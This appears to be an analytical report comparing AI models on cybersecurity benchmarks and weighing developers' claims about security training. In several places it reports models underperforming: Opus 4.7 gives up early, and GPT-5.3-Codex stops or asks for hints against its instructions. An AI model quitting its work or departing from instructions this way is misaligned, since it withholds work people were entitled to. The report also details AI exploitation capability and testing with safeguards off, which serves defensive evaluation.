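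Cybench and SCONE-bench require a model to both find vulnerabilities and exploit them. Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from four competitions. The model has to exploit a weakness in each target to retrieve a hidden string, but the targets are much smaller than a real codebase, and their designers made sure that each could be solved. Anthropic ran 35 of the challenges, and Mythos Preview solved every one in all ten attempts.

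In SCONE-bench, a model gets the code of a smart contract that real attackers have robbed, and has to find a flaw and take the contract's funds in a simulation. The original set had 405 contracts. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 newer contracts, giving each model eight attempts. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12, and its simulated thefts came to $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model's.

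Cheng and colleagues estimate that the total has doubled every 0.7 months since the release of Opus 4.5. This doubling time is a poor measure of how fast skill is growing, because one contract that holds a lot of money can change the total more than several that hold little. Mythos Preview's lead comes largely from contracts that few or no other models could exploit. The number of contracts exploited would be a better measure, though a coarse one with only 12 contracts.

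### Tests that hand over the flaw

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests only exploitation, using 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a short description and the patch, but no input that triggers the flaw. It has 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one tool use. V8's usual defences stay on.

The 16 capabilities it checks fall into five tiers:

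1. The model reaches the faulty code.
2. It triggers the flaw.
3. It reads or changes memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier that separates a web page's data from the rest of the program.
4. It reads or changes memory outside the sandbox.
5. It takes control of what the program executes.

Lee and Brumley number the tiers in the opposite direction. Programs check all 16 capabilities, and the checks for the higher tiers use new random values on every run. A model therefore can't pass by claiming success or by reusing an address from an earlier run.

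With three attempts at each of the 41 flaws, Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18. None of the eight publicly available models did so on any flaw under the same conditions. GPT-5.5 succeeded once when Lee and Brumley ran it in OpenAI's scaffold instead of theirs.

The lower tiers show differences between the models that the final result does not. Mythos Preview gained access to memory inside the sandbox on 35 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 13, Opus 4.7 on 12, Sonnet 4.6 on 10 and the small model Haiku 4.5 on none. The public models did best on flaws in which V8 treats one type of data as another while running WebAssembly, a compact format for programs on web pages. They made much less progress on flaws in the part of V8 that compiles JavaScript as it runs, whereas Mythos Preview exploited both kinds.

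*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests exploitation on a larger scale. Of its 898 flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to run code it has no permission to run and use that code to retrieve a hidden string. A second agent reads the record of the attempt to check that the first one used the intended flaw.

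With the standard defences off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 120, GPT-5.4 on 54 and Opus 4.6 on 15. Wang, Schiller and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on, and the numbers fell to 45, 21, 3 and 0. The researchers told Epoch AI that they think 60–70% of the 898 flaws can be exploited, so a perfect score would be about 580.

Anthropic had some influence on its own results. It ran the tests of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and Mythos Preview got an extra file of instructions. Claude was also the only judge of these runs, while two different agents judged most of the others. However, in a comparison with human reviewers, Claude gave the right verdict on 56 of 58 attempts, and an error rate that low couldn't explain the difference between 157 and 15.

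The strongest agents also found flaws that nobody had pointed out to them. Mythos Preview retrieved the string in another 69 tasks, and GPT-5.5 in another 90, by using a flaw other than the intended one. The main score excludes these successes. Usually the agents came across a more useful flaw while studying the intended one. Occasionally an agent decided the intended flaw was useless and searched the program for another. The programs were old versions, so some of these flaws may already have been public, but the results suggest that models good at exploitation can often find flaws too.

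Newer models did not always do better. Opus 4.7 succeeded on 7 tasks, fewer than half as many as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. It often concluded early that a flaw couldn't be exploited, then stopped trying. Its runs cost an average of $3.40 per task, compared with $21.76 for Opus 4.6. Its lower score may reflect less persistence rather than less skill.

### How much better was Mythos Preview on Firefox?

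Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to exploit Firefox, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic later turned the experiment into a formal test. The model gets 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox 147 and makes five attempts from each group, or 250 in total. For full credit, it must read a secret and copy it to another place, which a web page's JavaScript can't normally do. It gets half credit for partial control of the program.

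If Mythos Preview's 181 exploits came from 250 attempts, its success rate was about 72%. It gained partial control in another 29.

Almost all of Mythos Preview's 181 successes used the same two flaws, whichever group of crashes it started from. Across this test and a second version without those two flaws, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and not reliably. Choosing the best flaw is a useful skill, but successes that mostly reuse two flaws are much weaker evidence of broad ability than the same number of successes with different flaws.

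Sonnet 4.6 did better in the second version, which left out the two best flaws. Anthropic's testers suspect that in the first version it recognised those two but couldn't exploit them, and explored the others less thoroughly as a result. Its original score therefore understated what it could do with the other flaws.

### Scores by model

No single test covers every generation. Most published results that compare the latest models from several developers on the same tasks come from Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026). It has 60 tasks in which the agent must find and trigger a flaw without a description of it, and 56 in which the agent must repair a flaw.

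The table's CyberGym scores come from Wang, Shi and colleagues and from Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview. The ExploitBench and ExploitGym scores come from the researchers who built those tests. A dash means these sources list no score for the model.

| Model | Results published | CyberGym | ExploitBench: flaws with full control (of 41) | ExploitGym: successes (of 898) | CyberBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
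| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 17.9% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 2025 | 22.0% (300 tasks) | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April–May 2026 | 67% | – | 15 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April–May 2026 | 65% | 0 | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April–May 2026 | 83% | 18 | 157 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May 2026 | – | 0 | 12 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | May 2026 | – | – | 54 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | – | 0 | 7 | – |
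| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | – | 0 | 120 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | November 2026 | – | – | – | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | November 2026 | – | – | – | 65.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | – | – | – | 55.4%, or 74.6% with fewer safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | – | – | – | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | November 2026 | – | – | – | 78.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | November 2026 | – | – | – | 77.9% |

In the later models, skill at finding vulnerabilities and skill at exploiting them did not always improve together. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 places the model between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 in security skill. It reports that Opus 5 had become better at finding vulnerabilities but was still well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 5* notes the same pattern in the Firefox test, where Opus 5 had almost as many partial successes as Mythos 5 but far fewer full ones.

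### Contamination

Carlini and colleagues saw signs of contamination when they gave Mythos Preview known flaws in the Linux kernel. In a few cases, the model referred to published explanations of how to exploit the flaws.

Wang, Shi and colleagues found that three of four models did about equally well on CyberGym flaws disclosed before and after their training data ended. The fourth, GPT-4.1, reproduced 9.7% of the older flaws and 5.6% of the newer ones. A gap this large would occur by chance a little more than one time in ten if its true success rates were equal. With only 142 newer flaws, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also covers only models from 2025, and later models could have learned from discussions of CyberGym itself.

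Zero-days avoid the problem, and Anthropic turned to them when Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on most of the company's existing tests. But they are poorly suited to comparing scores across model generations. Testers can't calculate a success rate because they don't know how many flaws there are to find, and a flaw that has been fixed and published is no longer a zero-day when the next generation is tested.

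Testers can also use flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, so that they know the answer but the model can't have read it. The thefts from all 12 contracts in the newer version of SCONE-bench were reported after 1 January 2026, the latest cutoff of any model in the comparison. With only 12 contracts, each one is worth about 8 percentage points, and testing a model with a later cutoff would require new contracts.

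Memorization is unlikely to explain all of the progress on older flaws either. For one of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench, the public exploits worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee had privately discussed the same approach with someone who had written an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. He knew of no public description of it that the model could have copied.

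### Saturation

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer show which of them is better. Cybench is saturated, and Anthropic no longer considers it informative about its strongest models.

CyberGym may also have reached its ceiling, even though Mythos Preview scored 83%. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the intended flaw, and thinks the instructions don't make clear enough that only this flaw counts. Anthropic has reported that leading models pass more than 95% of tasks if any crash of the program counts. Some of the remaining failures may therefore come from the wording of the test.

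Saturation can make very different models look alike. When GPT-5.5 came out, it seemed about as good as Mythos Preview on several security tests, but both scored near the maximum on many of them. On ExploitBench, the count was 18 flaws for one model and none for the other. Epoch AI notes that some of the early comparisons also used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview.

Developers respond by replacing their tests, so later scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 still has a section on CyberGym, but CyberGym isn't among the five tests listed in the card for Opus 5. Most of the replacements measure exploitation. In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code. The closest was Anthropic's crash test, which outsiders can't run. The vulnerability-finding tasks in CyberBench partly fill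 this gap, but there are only 60.

Very hard tests have the opposite problem, because weaker models all score close to zero. An exploit usually needs several steps to all work. If it takes six independent steps and a model gets each one right half the time, the whole exploit works in 1.6% of attempts. If a newer model gets each step right 90% of the time, the exploit works in 53%. The success rate for each step has less than doubled, but the final score is 34 times as high. A similar effect may explain the jump from 2 to 181 on Firefox. Results for intermediate steps, like those in ExploitBench, help show whether progress was really so sudden.

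### Refusals

Wang, Schiller and colleagues tested most models under special access programmes with the developers' safety filters off. When they turned OpenAI's standard filters back on for GPT-5.5, its score fell from 120 to 0 because the filters blocked every attempt at an exploit, in 88% of cases before the agent had used any tools. Even without filters, GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks.

Vals AI counts refusals as failures on CyberBench, which probably explains why two of the newest models rank so low. In November 2026, Opus 5.5 was 40th out of 48 entries and GPT-6 Astra was 45th, behind many smaller and older models.

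Vals AI lists Opus 5.5 a second time with the label "CVP", which presumably stands for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. This programme gives approved security professionals access with less blocking (Anthropic, 2026). The second entry scored 74.6% and came ninth, less than 6 points behind the leader, while the ordinary version was 25 points behind. Safeguards therefore seem to account for about 19 of the 25 points, although some of the difference could be variation between runs.

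The scores support this explanation. CyberBench's published totals fit a simple average of the finding and repair scores. On that basis, 22 more successes among the 60 finding tasks and one more among the 56 repair tasks would account for the difference between the two Opus 5.5 entries. Other combinations would also fit, but safeguards that mainly blocked the search for vulnerabilities would produce a difference like this one.

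The evidence for GPT-6 Astra is less direct, because Vals AI lists no version of it with fewer safeguards. Its total of 41.1% is consistent with 46 successful repairs and no success on the finding tasks. Its attempts lasted about 4 minutes on average, compared with almost 11 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results would make sense if the model or its filters refused the finding tasks at the start.

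Astra scored 35 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberBench, but other tests make a lack of skill an unlikely explanation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the two OpenAI models on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware without planted flaws. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% and 17%. Astra most likely scored lower on CyberBench because it refused tasks, but confirming this would require a run with the safeguards off.

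### Why the scores rose

Newer models score higher on tests by different groups, on flaws they couldn't have read about, and in comparisons under the same limits, so the overall rise in performance is not in serious doubt. The rise is clearest for exploitation. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security tests, most of them measuring exploitation, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months.

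All the models in the main ExploitBench comparison used the same scaffold and had the same number of turns, so better tooling can't explain why Mythos Preview exploited 18 flaws and the others exploited none. But the models may have used different amounts of computation, because a model can reason for longer within each turn. Mythos Preview's attempts cost $204 on average and GPT-5.5's cost $51, which may reflect more computation, higher prices or both.

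It is much harder to tell which kind of training made the difference. Security training should help most with flaws that a program can check. All of these tests use such flaws, mostly memory errors, and there is no comparable series of scores for flaws that need human judgement, so the scores can't show whether models improved more on the checkable ones.

General ability doesn't fully explain the scores either. Anthropic's index of general capability combines the results of many tests. The system card for Mythos 5.1 scores Opus 5 at 160.7 on this index and Mythos 5 at 159.5, a difference well within the margin of error. Yet Mythos 5 is much better at exploitation. This could be because of its size, more security training, more practice with long tasks or something the index doesn't measure. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing how the two models' training differed.

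## Models whose developers added, omitted or tried to reduce security training

Developers rarely publish enough about training to explain a gap like this one, but for six recent models they have said whether they added security training, left it out or tried to reduce the model's security skills. Each of the six has a close relative, usually its predecessor, so comparing the two can work as a test even though nobody designed it as one. If security training explains most of the progress, models that got more of it should have clearly outperformed their relatives, and models that got none should have improved much less.

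The cleanest of these experiments involves OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, which the company made by training an existing model further.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes a deliberate attempt to improve Claude Sonnet 4.5's security skills. Until then, the company writes, Claude's success at capture-the-flag exercises had been a by-product of building generally useful assistants. A small research team worked on making Sonnet 4.5 better at finding vulnerabilities in code, patching them and testing simulated systems for weaknesses. The team avoided work that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation and writing malware.

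Anthropic says this work allowed Sonnet 4.5 to match or beat Opus 4.1, a slower and more expensive model released two months earlier. On Cybench, Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to solve a challenge in one attempt than Opus 4.1 was in ten. With ten attempts, it solved 76.5% of the 37 challenges Anthropic used, while Sonnet 3.7, from February 2025, had solved 35.9%. With a spending limit of $2 per flaw, it reproduced 28.9% of the flaws in CyberGym, compared with 17.9% for Sonnet 4. It also found previously unknown flaws in 5% of the targets, up from about 2%.

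These are large gains in skills that the team had worked on. But Anthropic compared Sonnet 4.5 with older models, not with a copy trained without the security work. A new general model may also have better pre-training and more programming practice, so the scores don't show how much of the gain came from the security work.

The patching results are even harder to interpret. Anthropic had Sonnet 4.5 repair flaws from CyberGym, and Claude judged 15% of the repairs equivalent to the official ones. That figure probably understates the true success rate, and there is no older model's score to compare it with. Anthropic also describes patching as an ability that emerged as Claude generally improved and that focused research could enhance. This is an odd description of a skill its own team had just been working on, and it suggests that the company wasn't sure how much the work had contributed.

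### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes this coding model, released that February, as the first that the company had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". The nearest comparison is its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

OpenAI's launch table gives the new model 77.6% on capture-the-flag challenges, about 10 points more than GPT-5.2-Codex. Scores rose more on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work (64.0% to 77.3%), and on OSWorld-Verified, which tests the use of ordinary desktop programs (38.2% to 64.7%). The score on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests changes to real software projects, barely rose (56.4% to 56.8%). Whether security improved faster than coding therefore depends on the coding test used.

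Even the 10-point rise is uncertain. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published the same day, reports that the model only matched GPT-5.2-Codex on a set of professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. That result uses pass@12, while the launch table doesn't define its set of challenges or the number of attempts. One guess is that the table counted single attempts at the same challenges. The results could then both be right, because a model can become more reliable on challenges it already solves without solving any new ones.

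Two other tests in the system card measure related skills. In one, CVE-Bench, a model tries to find and exploit flaws in web applications. OpenAI ran it without giving the models the source code. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%. Each model had three attempts at each of 34 challenges, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102.

The gain was much larger on OpenAI's cyber range, a set of simulated networks that the model has to attack from start to finish. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of the 15 scenarios at least once in 16 attempts, and GPT-5.2-Codex solved 8. Some of the gain is noise or recovery, since the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had solved 9, including two of the five that GPT-5.3-Codex solved and GPT-5.2-Codex did not. Solving one of the other three does look like better vulnerability research. The model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, take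 a copy of the program apart and find a way to exploit it. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI told them the memory addresses they needed. Another mainly required patience with an unreliable connection, which has little to do with finding flaws.

A test by the security company Irregular found no improvement in the skill that OpenAI had targeted. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes GPT-5.3-Codex as "materially similar" to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. The new model solved 72% of Irregular's tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 80% for the general model GPT-5.2.

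However, Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's scaffold, with web search, and the two older models in its own. If Irregular's scaffold suited these tasks better, it could have hidden an improvement. GPT-5.3-Codex also sometimes gave up or asked for hints, against its instructions, and Irregular had to restart it. The category also includes reverse engineering, cryptography and exploitation, and weaker results in those areas could have offset better vulnerability finding. Irregular's finding is good evidence against a large effect of the training but not against a small one.

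### OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores

The largest rise in OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores came before GPT-5.3-Codex. Scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*.

The 77.6% from February 2026 probably isn't comparable with the two earlier scores, so the rise of less than 2 points from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max isn't good evidence of how much direct training in finding vulnerabilities added. The same launch table lists GPT-5.2-Codex at only 67.4%. If all these scores came from one test, GPT-5.2-Codex would have been almost 9 points worse than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, yet OpenAI describes it as stronger in security than earlier models. The February table probably used different challenges or counted attempts differently.

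OpenAI says it had not yet directly trained any model to identify vulnerabilities during the earlier rise, when the score nearly tripled in three months, so something other than that training must have raised it.

Better coding and longer attempts are obvious possible explanations. GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex both use compaction, which condenses the record of a long session so that the model can keep working past the limit of its context window. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max already did this, it would have had an advantage over GPT-5 on long challenges. Training on capture-the-flag challenges is another possibility, because OpenAI's statement is about identifying software vulnerabilities and, read literally, doesn't rule out training on other security exercises.

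### GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6 Astra

In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which comes closer to a controlled comparison. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* describes it as a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI trained to find vulnerabilities, test how attackers could exploit them and help develop fixes. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* adds that the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set.

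On ExploitGym, a new general model brought a bigger improvement than specialisation did. The general model, Astra, scored 42.4%, about 10 points more than GPT-5.6 Cyber, the previous generation's specialised model, which scored 32.1%. Extra security training added about 6 points more, with GPT-6 Cyber scoring 48.5%. According to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, GPT-6 Cyber also beat Astra at finding flaws without the source code, finding 40.3% of them.

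The 6 points are what one more round of security training added to a model that was already very good at security. They don't measure the full value of such training, because Astra may have had a lot of it already. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, any of which could have included security tasks. OpenAI had also been training at least some of its models to find vulnerabilities since GPT-5.3-Codex.

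Refusals could also explain part of the difference in score, since Astra probably refuses more requests, as its CyberBench result suggests. They can't explain all of it, because OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber did better on most security tasks even when it counted only those that Astra attempted. The training to stay within scope might also have raised the score without making the model any better at writing exploits, because the original ExploitGym score excludes successes through an unintended flaw.

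OpenAI's earlier specialised models raise the same problem with refusals. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*, GPT-5.4-Cyber's main feature was that it refused fewer requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* says the company trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to find zero-days, build exploits and refuse fewer requests.

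GPT-5.5 and its specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, are the pair with the most published scores. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives their results on CyberGym and ExploitGym. The Executive Brief's *OpenAI upgrades GPT-5.5-Cyber, boosts exploit success, and launches Patch the Planet* adds results on SEC-bench Pro, which tests models on long searches for vulnerabilities and on writing proofs of concept. The last column of the table below shows what share of the general model's failures the specialised model eliminated. On CyberGym, the failure rate fell from 18.2% to 14.4%, a reduction of about a fifth.

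| Test | General model | Specialised model | Gain in points | Reduction in failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym | GPT-5.5: 81.8% | GPT-5.5-Cyber: 85.6% | 3.8 | 21% |
| SEC-bench Pro | GPT-5.5: 63.1% | GPT-5.5-Cyber: 69.8% | 6.7 | 18% |
| ExploitGym | GPT-5.5: 25.95% | GPT-5.5-Cyber: 39.5% | 13.6 | 18% |
| ExploitGym, November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra: 42.4% | GPT-6 Cyber: 48.5% | 6.1 | 11% |

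These scores are weak evidence that security training helps exploitation more than the reproduction of known flaws. The training seems to have raised the exploitation score by far more points, but GPT-5.5 also had far more room to improve on ExploitGym. The three gains are almost the same when measured by the proportional reduction in failures.

If GPT-5.5-Cyber outscored GPT-5.5 only because it never refused, GPT-5.5 must have refused about 4% of the CyberGym tasks and about a third of the ExploitGym tasks that it could solve. The CyberGym figure is believable, but GPT-5.4 declined only about 4% of ExploitGym tasks with the filters off. Most of the gain on ExploitGym therefore probably came from greater skill, unless GPT-5.5 was far more cautious than GPT-5.4 or OpenAI left some filters on.

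The two ExploitGym rows shouldn't be compared with each other. GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1%, lower than the 39.5% of its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, so OpenAI probably changed the set-up between the two tests.

General models improved greatly over the same period on tests of whole attacks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the hardest cyber range the institute has built. The range has stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones, and its designers planted no way in. With their safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra got through it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Neither successful model was a Cyber version.

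However, Astra barely improved on tasks that require avoiding detection. Irregular measured 52% for Astra and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.3-Codex had scored 53% on Irregular's tasks of this kind many months earlier, though the tasks may have changed since. General ability alone doesn't easily explain why evasion stayed flat while exploitation improved so much. OpenAI may have trained its models to find and exploit flaws but not to evade detection, or the remaining evasion tasks may be too hard for all of these models.

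### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 5

Mythos Preview was far better than Opus 4.6 at exploiting vulnerabilities, although Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model's security abilities. The two models belong to different lines, however, and their training could differ in almost any way.

Opus 5, released in July 2026, is a better test. It replaced Opus 4.8 at the same price, and Anthropic says it kept security tasks out of both models' training.

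Anthropic has worded this claim in different ways. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 says "We did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks" and that any security skill "likely" comes from general improvements. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says that the company "intentionally avoided" training the model on such tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8. The second wording is stronger, because a developer might include some security tasks without meaning to, but to intentionally avoid them it would presumably have to look for them and take them out.

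Anthropic ran the following tests with its safeguards off. The first two rows come from its crash test on open-source projects, which it calls OSS-Fuzz after Google's service. The current version of the test has about 830 entry points where a crash is known to be possible.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
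| OSS-Fuzz: complete takeovers | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Firefox 147: full exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Anthropic says it did not deliberately train either Opus model in security, but the newer one wrote about fifty times as many full exploits as the older one on ExploitBench and six times as many on Firefox. Seeing a similar jump within a single line of models makes the claim about Mythos Preview easier to believe.

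Opus 5's general skills had improved enough to make this plausible. On Frontier-Bench, a coding test, it more than doubled Opus 4.8's score at a lower cost per task. Anthropic also describes it as much better at checking its own work and trying again until it succeeds. Catching its own mistakes should help a model a lot on exploits with many steps.

The crash rate for Opus 4.8 is doubtful. Epoch AI, citing the Mythos 5 system card, gave it as 61.5%, but the Opus 5 system card gives 38.5%. Both sources give 80% for Mythos 5, so the test probably hadn't changed. The two figures for Opus 4.8 add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that one of them is the share of targets the model failed to crash. Opus 5 therefore improved on Opus 4.8 by either 41 or 18 percentage points.

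Some of the progress on the exploitation tests could also come from training on text about the flaws. Opus 5's training data run until May 2026. By then Mozilla had fixed the Firefox flaws, and Lee and Brumley had published ExploitBench. This is less of a concern in the crash test, where the model isn't told which flaw to look for.

Comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5 may be more informative, because the two models are about equal in general capability. The crash test supports Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 5 nearly matches Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but not at exploiting them. Anthropic also cites the Firefox test for this conclusion, but that test supplies the crashes, so it provides little evidence about finding vulnerabilities.

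This pattern would make sense if models could find flaws with general ability alone but needed more specific practice to exploit them. In its announcement, Anthropic mentions only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as models that it kept away from security tasks during training, so Mythos 5 may have practiced on some. Mythos 5.1, the next model in the line, also substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of the security tests that Anthropic reports.

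Other evidence suggests that the difference has less to do with security knowledge than with how well the models use long attempts. thezvi notes that on ExploitGym, Opus 5 comes close to Mythos 5 with a two-hour limit but falls behind when both have six hours. If the cause were weaker knowledge of exploitation, Opus 5 should also be well behind at two hours.

The AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on its cyber ranges and found no clear gap between it and Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. Opus 5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 8 of 10 attempts, about as well as the two Mythos models. On a better-defended network, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models. These networks contain outdated software, configuration mistakes and reused passwords, so the results reflect skill at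 carrying out an attack more than skill at discovering new flaws.

### Claude Opus 4.7

While training Opus 4.7, Anthropic experimented with reducing the model's security skills. Opus 4.7 had higher coding scores than Opus 4.6, but its CyberGym score was about the same, at 73.1% compared with 73.8% for Opus 4.6. CyberGym has about 1,500 tasks, so a difference that small could easily be chance.

An unchanged score could mean that the attempt failed completely, or that it worked to some extent and offset a rise that better coding would have caused. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which without knowing how Opus 4.7 would have scored without the intervention. Better coding doesn't always raise CyberGym scores, as seen in the 2025 models fine-tuned on code repair, so the score might not have risen even without the intervention.

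The model probably didn't lose much of its skill, since it nearly matched GPT-5.5 on the intermediate steps of ExploitBench. But it often gave up early on ExploitGym, which a model that has learned to avoid attacking software might do instead of refusing outright.

A simple test could show whether the intervention reduced Opus 4.7's effort or its skill. In half of its ExploitBench attempts with Opus 5, Anthropic had the scaffold send a message telling the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early. This raised the average only slightly, from 9.62 to 10.14 of the 16 capabilities, because Opus 5 was already persistent. If the same message helped Opus 4.7 much more, the intervention would have reduced its effort and left its skill mostly intact.

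Opus 4.7 looks like the product of a weak intervention, possibly one that made the model less persistent. This one attempt didn't remove much security skill, but developers may still be able to remove more. Tests of its successors suggest that simply leaving security tasks out of training doesn't keep the skill low either.

### What "not trained on cyber tasks" leaves open

What counts as a security task is partly a matter of definition. A developer might classify repairing the chat server's missing length check as programming. A company with a training mix like Xiaomi's could remove the small share labelled as security and truthfully say that it had avoided security tasks, while keeping every vulnerability repair among its programming tasks.

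These claims also don't address the security material in pre-training data, which is an even larger gap. Anthropic says it filters its training data, but its statements about Opus 5 cover only tasks, not the text the model was trained on. Removing all the security material would be difficult and would probably make the model worse at writing safe code.

A model can also learn from another model that had security training. Anthropic says Opus 5's training data include material generated by other models. If a more capable model wrote worked solutions to difficult debugging problems, Opus 5 could have picked up its habits of tracing data and questioning assumptions, even without any security tasks. Developers can also reuse training materials from earlier releases. Anthropic worked on finding and patching vulnerabilities for Sonnet 4.5 about half a year before Mythos Preview appeared. It says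 it didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview for security, but some of the earlier tasks may or may not have still been in use.

Safety training also includes some security training, because a developer has to train a model on security requests to teach it which ones to refuse. OpenAI trained GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex to be as helpful as possible on topics useful to both defenders and attackers, and to refuse harmful requests. GPT-5.2-Codex therefore had some security training, though this kind probably affects what a model is willing to do more than what it is able to do.

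Outsiders can't check developers' claims about security training because they can't see how the models were trained. For example, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists the size, architecture, training data and methods of Opus 5 as undisclosed. Outsiders can measure what a finished model does, but they can't work out which tasks taught it to do that. An auditor inside the company could read the list of reinforcement learning tasks and count those that involve vulnerabilities, but checking the pre-training data would take much longer.

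### What the developers gain from these accounts

A company that sells a general coding model benefits from saying that it didn't build a hacking tool. When Opus 5 came out, the programmer Simon Willison hoped that leaving out the security training would keep the US government from shutting the model down. Anthropic also warns that dangerous abilities come with general progress, and a model that acquired them without security training would support that warning.

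When Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, it was encouraging defenders to use Claude, so it had reason to advertise the work of a dedicated security team. OpenAI has a similar incentive with its Cyber models, which it offers only to approved customers. Customers have more reason to apply if the specialised model is clearly better than the general one.

None of this shows that the claims are false. Both companies would risk a lot by lying in a system card, and many of their employees would know. But a company can choose which true things to emphasise, and a phrase such as "not deliberately" is open to interpretation. The Opus 4.7 result is more credible in this respect, because Anthropic had nothing to gain from reporting that a model it had tried to weaken scored about the same as before.

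If the claims about Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are roughly right, training on security tasks is not necessary for large gains in either finding or exploiting flaws. The Cyber models show that such training can still add to those gains. We can't tell from these releases how good any of the models would have been if its developer had removed all the security material, including the patches and repair exercises.

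| Model | Developer's account of security training | Nearest comparison | Scores: comparison, then model | What else may have changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Added: a small team worked on finding and patching flaws | Claude Sonnet 4 | CyberGym: 17.9%, 28.9% | General training |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Added: the first OpenAI model directly trained to identify vulnerabilities | GPT-5.2-Codex | Irregular's vulnerability tasks: 75%, 72%; OpenAI's cyber range: 53%, 80% | General training; the scaffold in Irregular's test |
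| GPT-6 Cyber | Added: further training to find, exploit and fix flaws | GPT-6 Astra | ExploitGym: 42.4%, 48.5% | Fewer refusals; training to stay within scope |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Omitted: security abilities not explicitly trained | Claude Opus 4.6 | ExploitGym: 15, 157 successes | A different line of models |
| Claude Opus 5 | Omitted: security tasks intentionally avoided | Claude Opus 4.8, also without security tasks | ExploitBench: 2, 99 full exploits | General training; newer training data |
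| Claude Opus 4.7 | Reduced: experiments with lowering security skill | Claude Opus 4.6 | CyberGym: 73.8%, 73.1%; ExploitGym: 15, 7 successes | Better coding; less persistence |

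## Controlled training experiments on open models

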